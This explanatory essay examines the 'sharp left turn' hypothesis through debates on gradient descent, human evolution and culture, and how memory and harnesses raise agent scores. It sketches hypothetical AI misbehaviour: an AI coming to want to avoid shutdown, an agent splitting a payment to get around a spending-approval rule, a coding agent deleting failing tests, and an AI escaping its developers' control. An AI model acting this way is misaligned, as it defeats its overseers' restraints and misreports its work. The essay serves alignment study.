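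Soares's preferences among the plans fit this expectation. He looks more favorably on John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which is a search for a common form that concepts take in any mind. If the work succeeded, people could find the concepts inside an AI even after the AI had learned a great deal on its own, with or without gradients. Soares doubts that the work will succeed, but he thinks it addresses the right problem.

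### Four ways the hypothesis could depend on gradient descent

"The hypothesis assumes gradient descent" could mean any of four things:

- Gradient training builds the system.
- The sudden gains arrive through gradient updates.
- Developers install and correct alignment through gradient updates.
- Some outer optimizer builds the system, with or without gradients.

The hypothesis does not assume that the system is built by gradient descent. Soares's one real example of a turn is the human species, which natural selection produced without calculating a gradient. If good reasoning is an attractor, as he argues, other methods could reach it too. Gradient training matters mainly for the evidence, because studies of gradient-trained networks are most informative about systems built the same way and would be a weaker guide to a system built by evolutionary search or by a programmer.

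The sudden gains could come through gradient updates, though they don't have to. A commenter under Pope's post gave the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without new data from people, and became superhuman within days as its weights improved. The commenter thought that language models could not yet learn this way, and that a method that let them do so reliably might cause a fast takeoff. Someone else replied that this would require a sudden, large improvement in algorithms, and saw no particular reason to expect one here.

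AlphaZero also shows a limit to Hebbar's argument. Its score measured only whether it won, so its updates contained information only about winning games. So even if every gain comes through gradient updates, alignment keeps pace only if the score also reflects what people want. Developers would still have some advantages, since they could pause training and test each saved version.

The hypothesis comes closest to needing gradient descent in its claim about alignment. Soares gives two reasons why alignment would fail. The first is that developers can't correct a system quickly if their corrections work through gradient updates and its gains don't. This assumes that developers rely on gradient updates for alignment. The second is that a more capable system has stronger incentives to get around its restraints, which could apply to restraints of any kind. For example, someone might instruct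 an agent in its prompt to ask before spending more than 100 euros. If the agent has a strong enough incentive to make a purchase, it might split a 900-euro bill into ten payments of 90 euros.

Soares's argument depends on a broader assumption, that developers can shape a system's aims only through feedback or rules that cover a limited range of cases. Gradient training on scored answers is the main example today. If developers could instead find an AI's aim inside it and edit it directly, the prediction that alignment fails would lose much of its support.

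An outer optimizer isn't necessary either. Suppose a programmer writes a planning system by hand and gives it the goal of reducing the number of reported accidents. A weak version might suggest better lighting, while a much more capable one might find it easier to stop people from filing reports. No outer optimizer chose that goal, but pursuing it still leads to bad results as the system becomes more capable. The comparison with human evolution does need an outer optimizer, because it contrasts what natural selection favoured with what people want. If Pope is right that the comparison fails, Soares loses his main evidence, but critics would still have to answer his argument about attractors and incentives.

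The table applies these results to the three main claims that Krakovna and colleagues found in the hypothesis.

| Possible assumption | Claim 1: capabilities generalize to many new domains | Claim 2: alignment techniques that used to work fail | Claim 3: people can't prevent the transition or align the system in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient training builds the system | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
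| The sudden gains arrive through gradient updates | Not needed | Not needed; the claim is more plausible if they come from elsewhere | Not needed; developers have more control if they do |
| Developers install and correct alignment through gradient updates | Not needed | Needed only in a broader form: feedback or rules cover a limited range of cases | Not needed, but faster ways to correct a system would weaken the claim |
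| Some outer optimizer builds the system | Not needed | Needed for the comparison with evolution, but not for the claim | Not needed |

Max H was therefore right that the hypothesis doesn't depend on how an AI becomes capable. But the method affects how likely the hypothesis is, because it determines how much feedback developers can give while the AI's abilities grow. Predicting that the decisive gains will come from outside SGD does not refute the sharp left turn, and Soares predicts much the same thing.

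### Does learning between gradient steps create new aims?

A reader of Soares's 2022 post asked what goes wrong when an AI learns without gradient descent. The reader understood that an AI which learns a lot between updates could form a harmful plan and carry it out before anyone corrected it, but didn't see why this kind of learning should make the AI's aims worse. Perhaps it only defeats alignment methods that rely on gradient updates, and the wrong aims come from elsewhere. For example, training may have instilled an unintended goal, or the AI may be trying to take control of its reward signal.

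Another commenter imagined a model that thinks, acts and learns for a billion subjective seconds, or nearly 32 years, between two gradient descent updates to its weights. An AI that did a year's worth of thinking every day would get through that much in about a month.

*A lens on the sharp left turn* uses the term "optimization slack" for the room that an inner learner has before the outer process corrects it. Slack depends on how much information the feedback contains as well as how soon it arrives. If an agent gets a single mark out of ten for a week's work, the mark may arrive promptly but contain too little information to show which decisions were bad.

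Slack can explain why a wrong aim survives, but not where it came from. Soares seems to think most wrong aims exist before the turn. In his discussion of ELK, he says the AI's new abilities make relevant a number of "misalignments which it previously didn't notice within itself". He also imagines an AI that has learned to make diamond-like things in many training environments. He expects it to do something else after the turn, much as humans invented birth control. One way to read this is that the AI never quite aimed at diamonds, and nobody could tell until it had more options.

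The desire to avoid shutdown fits less well. Soares writes that the AI "starts wanting" to avoid it, so the desire is new. But the incentive is instrumental, so the AI has only learned a new way to pursue a goal it already had.

An AI could also pick up an aim that isn't in its weights. A later reply to the reader's question noted that a language model can now save knowledge, code and strategies for thinking in its context or in a database. The reply compared this to a change in the model's values, but one that happens in its "extended cognition" rather than inside the model. Suppose that after a week of failed tests, a coding agent writes "keep failed tests at zero" in the notes it reads every morning. A month later, it can either repair a difficult test or delete it, and the note makes deleting it more attractive. The agent's training may never have taught it to put the number of failed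 tests above working software.

If the wrong aim is in a note, developers could delete the note without changing the weights, which is easier than retraining the model, provided they can find it. Retraining the model alone would not remove the note. But if the wrong aim is in the weights, deleting the agent's notes would remove some of its new skills and leave the aim in place.

New aims can also arise without a long gap between updates. The commenter who described the billion seconds pictures future AI differently, with training code that learns continuously, as a brain does over a lifetime. This might produce millions of small left turns instead of one large one. The AI would learn that objects persist when it can't see them, that it is a program running on a computer, and how physics works. Each discovery would almost certainly make it more capable, and any of them could upset its alignment.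 Some of this learning would use gradient descent.

The reader's question therefore matters most if alignment training goes well. If training leaves an AI with a wrong aim, the loss of correction is enough for Soares to explain how that aim could become dangerous. But if training gives the AI the right aims, he needs a reason why further learning would change or overpower them. His argument from incentives is weaker here, because an AI that really wants people to be able to correct it has less reason to resist shutdown. The reader also said that Soares had given only an analogy for learning without gradient descent, which was that humans kept learning without further help from evolution.

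## Does human evolution show that learning outside the outer optimizer takes over?

Human evolution is Soares's main evidence that an inner learner (here, the brain) can gain abilities much faster than the process that built it (natural selection). Homo sapiens appeared about 300,000 years ago and took up farming about 12,000 years ago. Human abilities have grown fastest since then, while the brain's basic design has changed very little. The growth came mostly from culture, the knowledge and habits that people learn from one another. The Moon landing, for example, did not require many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

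People also did not adopt inclusive genetic fitness as a goal, even after they understood it. Soares notes that apes eat because they are hungry, have sex because it feels good, and can't reason about genes. Humans can, but they used their reasoning to invent condoms. If AI followed the same pattern, a network's own learning would overtake gradient descent, and the network would not pursue what gradient descent had rewarded.

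Either part of the analogy could hold without the other. A learner could overtake its outer optimizer and still aim at what the optimizer selected for, or it could pursue something else without ever becoming very capable.

### Half a second of learning

Pope attributes the leap in human capabilities to culture, which let humans pass on part of what they had learned. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but in his account all of that learning is lost when they die. Only their genes carry information to the next generation, and natural selection adjusts those genes just once per generation.

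Pope supports this with a rough calculation. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, culture still gains about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

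The calculation multiplies three numbers:

speed of culture relative to genes = brain updates per generation × fraction passed on × value of a brain update relative to a genetic one

Pope sets the last number at 1 and thinks it is probably higher, because the brain probably has a better learning method than natural selection. It could also be much lower, since one round of selection acts on thousands of genes across a whole population. But even if a genetic update were worth 1,000 brain updates, culture would still be about 120 times faster, so it makes sense that culture overtook genetic evolution once knowledge began to build up.

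It is less clear that the calculation explains why this happened to humans. The brain updates 1.2 billion times in a generation, so culture would match genes if people passed on only about one part in a billion of what they learned. That is a single update, or half a second of learning in 20 years.

### Why did other animals build no civilization?

Many animals pass on far more than that. If a lion cub learns an hour's worth of its mother's hunting experience, it gains 7,200 updates by Pope's measure. Lions should then have a culture that advances thousands of times faster than their genes, but they don't.

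Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Pope's account that if passing on more learning was such an easy gain, it is strange that it didn't evolve, since animals already had many ways to pass on information without genes. Parents teach their young, mothers influence their offspring through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also pointed to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. They make up about 10% of the neurons in some parts of the monkey brain, and he thinks they could carry a lot of information from parent to child.

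Pope replied that these channels are already at capacity. Lions know more than their genes alone would provide because they learn from their parents, but each generation gets roughly the same head start, so the total doesn't grow. A reader defended him similarly under Kulveit's post, arguing that young beavers don't learn to build better dams from their parents' dam. The reader thought Pope's argument would hold if he said that animals fail to improve on what they inherit, rather than that they inherit nothing.

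This correction is reasonable, but it changes the explanation. The difference between humans and lions becomes whether each generation can add knowledge faster than it forgets, rather than what fraction of its knowledge it passes on.

In a simple model, a small difference in how much existing knowledge helps discovery can determine whether a group's knowledge levels off or keeps growing. Suppose that each generation keeps 90% of the previous generation's knowledge, discovers ten new things by luck, and uses what was already known to make further discoveries equal to 5% of the old stock. The new stock is then 0.95 times the old stock plus 10, and it levels off at 200. If existing knowledge yields 15% instead of 5%, and the group still keeps 90%, the multiplier is 1.05 and the stock grows without limit.

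Kulveit's alternative is a threshold of this kind. He compares it to an epidemic's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. At 0.95 the disease dies out, and at 1.05 it spreads. People also pass ideas to one another, and once each person who holds an idea passes it to more than one other on average, ideas can spread, vary and compete. Kulveit describes this as a second evolutionary search, over ideas instead of genes, that found fire, language and trade.

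In this account, our ancestors could have been able to pass on knowledge long before anything dramatic happened. Kulveit imagines a world in which they gain a large advantage by repeating one exact string of 128 bits. They might have lacked only the string, while already having more than enough memory and skill at imitation to pass it on.

He doesn't claim to know that this is what happened. Other possible explanations include competition to outwit one another, life in larger groups, and selection against aggression. Comparing people with chimpanzees today can't show which explanation is right, because human genes have spent thousands of generations adapting to life with culture. Children's skill at learning from others may be a result of the change rather than its cause. Kulveit compares this to chihuahuas, which are more harmless than wolves, though nobody would explain their origin by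 a reserve of harmlessness in their ancestors.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for about 96% of their history, but that pattern would look much the same whether something important changed late or knowledge compounded slowly throughout. If knowledge grew by 0.1% per generation (an invented rate) for 15,000 generations, it would increase more than three-million-fold, and half of the increase would come in the last 14,000 years.

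For AI developers, the two explanations differ mostly in how much warning they would give. If Pope is right, developers can look for a huge store of discarded learning and check whether a system is about to start using it. A threshold would be harder to predict, because a system just below it would gain a little and then level off. Pope's dismissal of the evolution analogy depends on the claim that the human leap is fully understood, and Kulveit's objection undercuts that claim. As Kulveit himself says, the objection does not make evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn.

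### Is there a similar reserve in AI training?

Pope's claim about AI can be right even if his history is wrong. He argues that developers already avoid the waste he sees in evolution. They use most of their computation to train a single large network, and they keep the weights. To copy evolution, they would have to let a network take billions of learning steps, delete it, make one small change to the code and start again.

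Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He doubts that all the computation OpenAI used to tune the design would equal that of the final training run, let alone exceed it many times over. He also mentions a method of nested learning that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

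Developers throw away some work when they train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computation than the one before it. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + ..., or about 11% as much as the newest. Even if computation only doubled each time, perfect reuse of earlier work would at most double the total computation. In Pope's account, humans gained access to roughly a billion times more.

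He concludes that a developer could repeat the human leap, for the same reasons it happened to humans, only by doing three things:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose own training objective doesn't mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

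Pope compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. If its cars explode, other manufacturers learn nothing about the safety of their own. He accepts that AI could advance very quickly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research, but he sees no reason to use human evolution to predict how that would happen.

This claim is better supported than Pope's account of prehistory, because developers know how they use their own computation. But outsiders often have to estimate it, as Pope does for GPT-4, and his argument describes how developers worked in April 2023. A reader who summarized the argument noted that training used the vast majority of computation and that running finished models used comparatively little. Saving everything a model learned while in use would therefore add little. This reasoning weakens as developers use more computation to run models.

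Kulveit also sees waste that Pope's comparison leaves out. If a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, the model no longer has that information. Across millions of conversations, this loss looks rather like what happens when animals die and their learning dies with them. Much of what users explain may be trivial or already in the training data, so the number of conversations alone doesn't show how much useful learning is lost.

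### Does a repeat require all three conditions?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Pope's three conditions are much stricter than necessary. In his view, an inner optimizer is equally dangerous whether developers create it deliberately or by accident, and it doesn't have to be obvious. He also sees no reason it would need billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer, as long as it is better at the relevant tasks than the process supposed to correct it.

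Learning outside the outer optimizer could take over even while the outer optimizer is still operating. Natural selection never stopped acting on human culture. For example, a religious order that forbids its members to have children can't grow through births, which limits its size. Mowshowitz thinks this sort of correction worked fairly well while culture changed slowly. It works worse now because a culture can change many times within a human lifetime. Supervision could fail in the same way if it arrives too late.

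Pope claimed only that a sharp left turn with the same causes as the human one would require his conditions. Mowshowitz's reply does not refute that claim. It is a stronger objection to the practical conclusion that developers are safe because they would never do anything so foolish. An inner learner with a hundredfold advantage might cause a sharp left turn, and nobody has shown how small an advantage would be enough.

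Mowshowitz also rejects Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if civilization had instead developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring. What actually happened must therefore be at least slightly worrying.

A commenter under Mowshowitz's post defended Pope by arguing that evolution and AI development share some causes, but that these play different roles in each. On this view, someone could confidently predict the human leap and still think that AI development will have no alignment problems, because evolution worked so differently.

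Either can be right, depending on how predictable the human leap was. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely. In one, capable learners generally overtake the process that built them, so the human leap was certain. In the other, this happens only in unusual conditions such as evolution's. If Pope's bottleneck made the human leap 80% likely under the second theory, seeing it raises the probability of the first from 50% to only about 56%. If the leap was 10% likely, the probability rises to about 91%.

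So calling human evolution weak evidence is defensible if Pope has correctly explained the human case, though saying it provides none goes too far. Kulveit's objection makes Pope's explanation less certain, so the evidence is harder to dismiss.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Before Pope's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given a different reason not to expect an AI to leap ahead as humans did. He argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that made humans so powerful. He writes that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology", doing science or building up culture (quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). A chimpanzee's daily tasks have little to do with these skills.

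If so, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence of how quickly intelligence improves when something selects for it directly. Chimpanzees would be nearly useless as employees because nothing selected them for useful work. Developers do select AI for useful work, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee might already do much of what a human can. On this account, AI would grow more useful gradually, without a long period of near-uselessness followed by a sudden leap.

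AI researcher Ngo posed a follow-up question in the title of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*. One reply was that there must have been, since humans evolved, and that a better question was whether AI developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. Evolution could leave such a change unused for millions of years because it didn't help a chimpanzee survive, but developers competing to build better systems have reason to try it as soon as they think of it.

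This depends on what developers measure. They can easily test whether a model writes working code, but if they have no good test for whether an AI can build on its own discoveries for months, that ability could lag behind and then improve suddenly once someone worked on it.

Christiano's argument is also mainly about speed. Ngo points out that even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than mainstream views predict. Christiano's argument does not establish whether developers could correct an alignment failure they had time to notice.

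### Selection, accumulation and the story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed lessons, but he thinks Pope's account of human culture omits too much. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he finds his three ingredients of open-ended discovery (generation, selection and accumulation) in both biological evolution and science.

He thinks Pope focuses on the first ingredient by emphasizing how much humans can transmit. Language models are also good at absorbing and passing on information, so Pope doesn't expect them to make a leap like the one from apes to humans. But transmission without selection can fill a culture with nonsense, and a million agents that share notes won't make much progress if they copy bad notes as readily as good ones.

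Selection can work by testing ideas against new evidence, as when a mutation helps an animal survive or an experiment fails. It can also work by judging whether an idea is plausible and fits with what one already knows. For the second, Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics, without any new data.

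Pope claims that an AI will have trouble becoming competent in a new field until it gathers data there. Byrnes thinks that good judgment also determines how much a researcher can learn from each measurement. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of laboratory work, and many published papers contain useful results that nobody has analysed properly. An AI with excellent judgment might therefore advance faster than the number of its experiments would suggest. It would still need experiments wherever several plausible theories fit the existing data.

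Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a brain that learns and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa and adjusts it until they behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone and returns in 2025.

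Ev finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Some take hormones to avoid having children. The drives she designed still work, but people have used their knowledge to create options that didn't exist when she tested them. The environments of other species she designed have sometimes changed in ways she didn't expect too, but humans surprise her most because they changed their own environment so much and so quickly.

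Ev corresponds to a team of AI programmers, and human learning within a lifetime corresponds to AI training. Ev writes one design and lets it learn, as programmers do. This avoids Pope's main objection, which applies to a slow outer optimizer that throws away a billion steps of learning at a time. Byrnes also expects that Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years, so her surprise doesn't depend on a single release of stored-up learning.

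Ev is absent throughout the story, so one of Pope's conditions still holds. Byrnes accepts that closer supervision would make a big difference. He also considers the objection that Ev was careless and that much of what surprised her was predictable. He hopes AI programmers will do better, but thinks it is hard to predict what a system will want once it can invent options its designers never imagined.

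The story is limited as evidence because Byrnes chose the details. It shows how good behaviour in a test environment could give way to something unexpected without any of evolution's peculiarities, but it can't show how often that would happen. Its best evidence is its account of how people's behaviour changed as their options grew, which isn't fiction.

### Have humans stayed aligned with fitness?

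Yudkowsky's older essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes the gap between evolved drives and fitness. Human taste buds suited a world where people were close to starving and ate foods like apples and roast rabbit, but people still follow them now that chocolate is cheap. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022), Soares argued that people regularly trade off genetic fitness against other things they value. Byrnes adds that if people did maximize fitness, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors.

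Jacob Cannell (2023) takes the opposite view in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He thinks Soares is criticizing a detail of evolution's solution and ignoring how well that solution scores. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species, despite using condoms. He also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, there might be ruins of civilizations built by earlier intelligent animals that died out, but he knows of none.

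Commenters objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not a larger total number of genes. One gave the example of a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone in the species. Suppose carriers always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene reduces everyone's offspring by 20% once it is universal. The gene will still spread, even though the species will then produce only 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before.

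Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that his argument would hold for any reasonable measure, since humans have not failed by any of them. He is comparing human evolution with an AI disaster that ends in human extinction, which would score zero. He has a point on that comparison, because humans gained enormous new abilities without wiping out what natural selection had favoured.

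But Soares sets a higher standard than survival. He argues that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness. Many people want children, but they also want careers and free time, and most stop after a few. An AI that gave human welfare a similar place among its goals might keep some people alive and use nearly everything else for other purposes. Soares would call that outcome a failure even though Cannell could count it as a success.

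The absence of ruins from earlier intelligent species is also weak evidence. If no other species ever reached human intelligence, it can't show how often intelligent species survive. That leaves humans as the only case, and the outcome isn't settled yet. Reliable contraception is very recent on an evolutionary timescale. A commenter under Cannell's post expected groups with high birth rates to replace those with low ones, which would restore the link between behaviour and fitness. Another replied that culture now changes too quickly for evolution to be the main influence.

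Some of the disagreement comes from treating fitness as a goal. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that evolution did not literally optimize humans for fitness. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the traits it favours include hunger and a taste for sweetness. People still have those drives and act on them. On this view, evolution suggests that trained tendencies can survive a huge change in circumstances. That would reassure a developer who had trained the right tendencies, but it would be less comforting to one who had trained stand-ins for them, as evolution did when it gave people a desire for sex instead of a desire for descendants.

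Pope also argues that people acquire their values by learning from scratch in the world they are born into, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than like one trained system in two environments. On this view, the use of contraception would not be analogous to a trained AI misbehaving when its circumstances change. Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring, because developers will also keep training more capable systems on new data, and what those systems value would depend on the details.

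Pope adds that evolution couldn't reward fitness directly. Fitness depends on descendants who may be born long after the behaviour that produced them, so the brain's rewards had to track things that happen sooner. Developers have the advantage of being able to reward a much wider range of behaviour, but their scores are often stand-ins too. For example, a rater who approves advice today may not find out for years whether it was good.

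Katja Grace (2024) uses a broader sense of natural selection to defend humanity's record in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*. She accepts that if people cared about spreading their genes as much as possible, they would use today's wealth to raise families of fifty children. But she thinks natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. Humans could do extremely well by that standard if they spread to other galaxies, although she also sees a large chance that they will destroy themselves first.

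A commenter replied that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that humans pursue them. An AI could do the same whatever its developers had wanted. An AI that escaped its developers' control and spread across the galaxy would do very well by Grace's standard, even though its developers would have failed.

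## How can a system improve while its weights stay fixed?

In a 2022 analysis of the sharp left turn, Krakovna and colleagues listed several ways an AI might start to learn faster than gradient descent can teach it. The weights stay the same in all of them. The AI might write documents to itself or search for better prompts. Developers might give it a memory, and its knowledge might then grow to some critical point. If they tried to limit its memory, it might still store information elsewhere in the world and read it later. An explanation of how to reason step by step might also let it do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's.

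By 2026, developers had built some version of most of these. Summaries that a system keeps for itself are an ordinary product feature. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex keep a model's private reasoning from one step to the next and use compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. Some research systems search over prompts. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent with a "Refiner", a separate model call that rereads the record of a run and rewrites the agent's prompt, memories and skills while the run continues.

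Researchers have also added memory. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, gave coding agents a complete log of everything they had observed and done, which the agents could search with code. The same agents, run without the log for comparison, made their own memory out of files. 59% of their tool calls managed their workspace, and about half of those calls wrote to it. Nobody had forbidden this, but it suggests that limiting an agent's memory would be difficult as long as the agent can save files.

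Of the improvements Krakovna and colleagues imagined, a faster way of thinking has the weakest real counterpart. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning in a set of puzzle games and turned on compaction, the model scored about three times as high while producing a sixth as much output. It no longer had to work out the game again before every move. But OpenAI switched these features on from outside, whereas the imagined model gets faster because of something it reads.

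### Learning from the current input

In-context learning occurs when a model improves at a task by using material in its current input. Suppose a shop labels its products with its own code, and a user pastes ten products and their codes into a chat. The model may label the eleventh product correctly, although nobody trained it on that code. It can't do this in a new chat without the examples.

*Attention* makes this possible. It lets a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, combine information from different places in its input. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how this can amount to learning in a simple case, a single layer of linear attention. For each example in the input, the layer multiplies three numbers: the example's key, the example's value, and the new case's query. It then adds up the products and scales the total.

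The two earlier taxi rides were 2 kilometres for 6 euros and 1 kilometre for 2 euros, and the task now is to predict the fare for 3 kilometres. Ordinary gradient descent could start with w = 0. The gradients for the two rides are then −24 and −4, with an average of −14. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w to 1.4, so the predicted fare is 4.20 euros.

A linear attention layer gets the same answer without ever storing w. It uses the distances as keys, the fares as values and the new distance as the query:

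0.1 × (2 × 3 × 6 + 1 × 3 × 2) = 0.1 × 42 = 4.2

The two methods agree for any set of rides. At w = 0, the gradient is just −2 times the average of distance × fare, so one gradient step followed by a prediction gives

prediction = (2 × learning rate / number of rides) × Σ (distance × fare) × new distance

which is what the layer computes. If the input contains rides from a city that charges 1 euro per kilometre instead, the same layer predicts 1.50 euros, and so does one gradient step. The layer's own weights determine which numbers serve as keys and values, and they are the same for both cities.

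More layers can take more steps. After the first step, the predictions for the two known rides are still 3.20 and 0.60 euros too low. If the first layer passes on these errors, a second layer can use them as values and add 0.1 × (2 × 3 × 3.2 + 1 × 3 × 0.6) = 2.1 to the prediction for the new ride. This raises the prediction to 6.30 euros, closer to the 8.40 euros that the best single weight would give.

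This shows only that such weights exist, but *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* also reports that training finds them. A layer trained with Adam on a stream of new regression problems had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs unlike those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that the weights with the lowest training loss implement one gradient step, for a single linear attention layer and problems of this kind. The result depends partly on how the inputs are distributed.

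Gradient descent can therefore produce a network that runs a second gradient descent as it processes its input. The developers' loss measures errors over all of training, but the inner step reduces errors on the examples in the current input. If a user supplies false fares, the layer will learn a false price, and the developers' loss is not used in that step. So a gain that comes "from outside SGD" may still come from gradient-like learning that leaves the weights unchanged.

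Whether real language models learn this way is disputed. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) describes work that notes the similarity between linear attention and gradient descent and claims that transformers perform implicit fine-tuning as they read. But it also cites a proof that a transformer can fit a line by ridge regression using a direct formula, without gradual steps. A network could therefore learn from examples in more than one way, and proving that a transformer can run an algorithm doesn't show that a trained model does. The paper also questions whether plain self-attention is suited to in-context learning in general tasks. The 2022 experiment differed greatly from normal language training because it used noiseless data and scored only the last token. Gradient-like learning inside a large language model is a reasonable conjecture, but these results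 don't establish it.

### What longer reasoning, tools and memory add

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of its input for the next, so the model can build on its own conclusions. Tools let it run programs, and memory lets it return to results that no longer fit in its input.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good benchmark for measuring how much this adds, because it consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The score rewards efficiency, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only (1/2)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels also count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the AI solved 60% of the games.

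GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games in the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI measured 38.3% in a setup that retained the reasoning and used compaction. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model on the same games in a more elaborate harness. There, the agent writes a program that simulates the game, corrects it whenever a prediction fails, and searches it for a plan once the predictions are reliable. OpenAI and NVIDIA each measured their own setup.

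*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides a more independent comparison from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship model, on games that are not public. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

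| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, Astra scored much higher at maximum effort than at low effort, though it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. In the Provider Adapter harness, effort made little difference. The best Provider Adapter run scored higher than the best Standard run and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

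The widely quoted comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% exaggerates how much of the progress came from training. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 37 points. The split between model and harness might look different if ARC Prize had changed the harness first, since a score near 100% has little room to rise.

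The model gained those 37 points without new weights, but the gain depended on its training. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long. The Standard harness leaves out some of what the model learned to work with, and the Provider Adapter restores it. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI published its higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize responded that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a sensible way to rank models, but it can underestimate what a model will do in its developer's own products.

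Memory alone may add very little. Fox and colleagues gave OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 the complete log but only let it read files, and it scored 23.1%. It scored 24.0% with a full set of coding tools but no log, and 41.2% with both. Most of the gain came from letting the model analyse the log with Python. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. The agent with the log wrote a simulator of the game, searched for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, the average was 34.2%.

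Scaffolds can also help by taking a decision away from the model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent with one designed for ARC-AGI-3. Letting a simple script restart lost games closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap between them, even though the general agent's instructions already explained when to restart.

### The same scaffold on weaker and stronger models

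Models learn during training how to write a simulator or decide which old observation matters, so a scaffold should help some models more than others. Rodionov's maze experiment tests this fairly directly. An agent went through seven tutorial mazes with open maps, then faced a maze whose map was hidden. It kept its conversation and files throughout, so it could use what it had learned. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol received the same code, prompts and tutorials.

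The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score at both levels of reasoning effort and with both versions of the prompt. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, but at maximum effort the effects were smaller and mixed. Rodionov ran each condition only two or three times, so the smaller differences could be chance. But GPT-5.5's score fell in all four comparisons, which suggests that the weaker model couldn't use the experience well enough to make up for the distraction.

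*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a similar drawback in other models. With a scratchpad for long tasks, six of the ten models tested did worse and four did about the same. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The paper suggests that mid-range models could use the scratchpad but couldn't handle the extra work. The design of the memory probably matters too, because a scratchpad holds only what the model writes down, while the log in Fox and colleagues' experiments holds everything.

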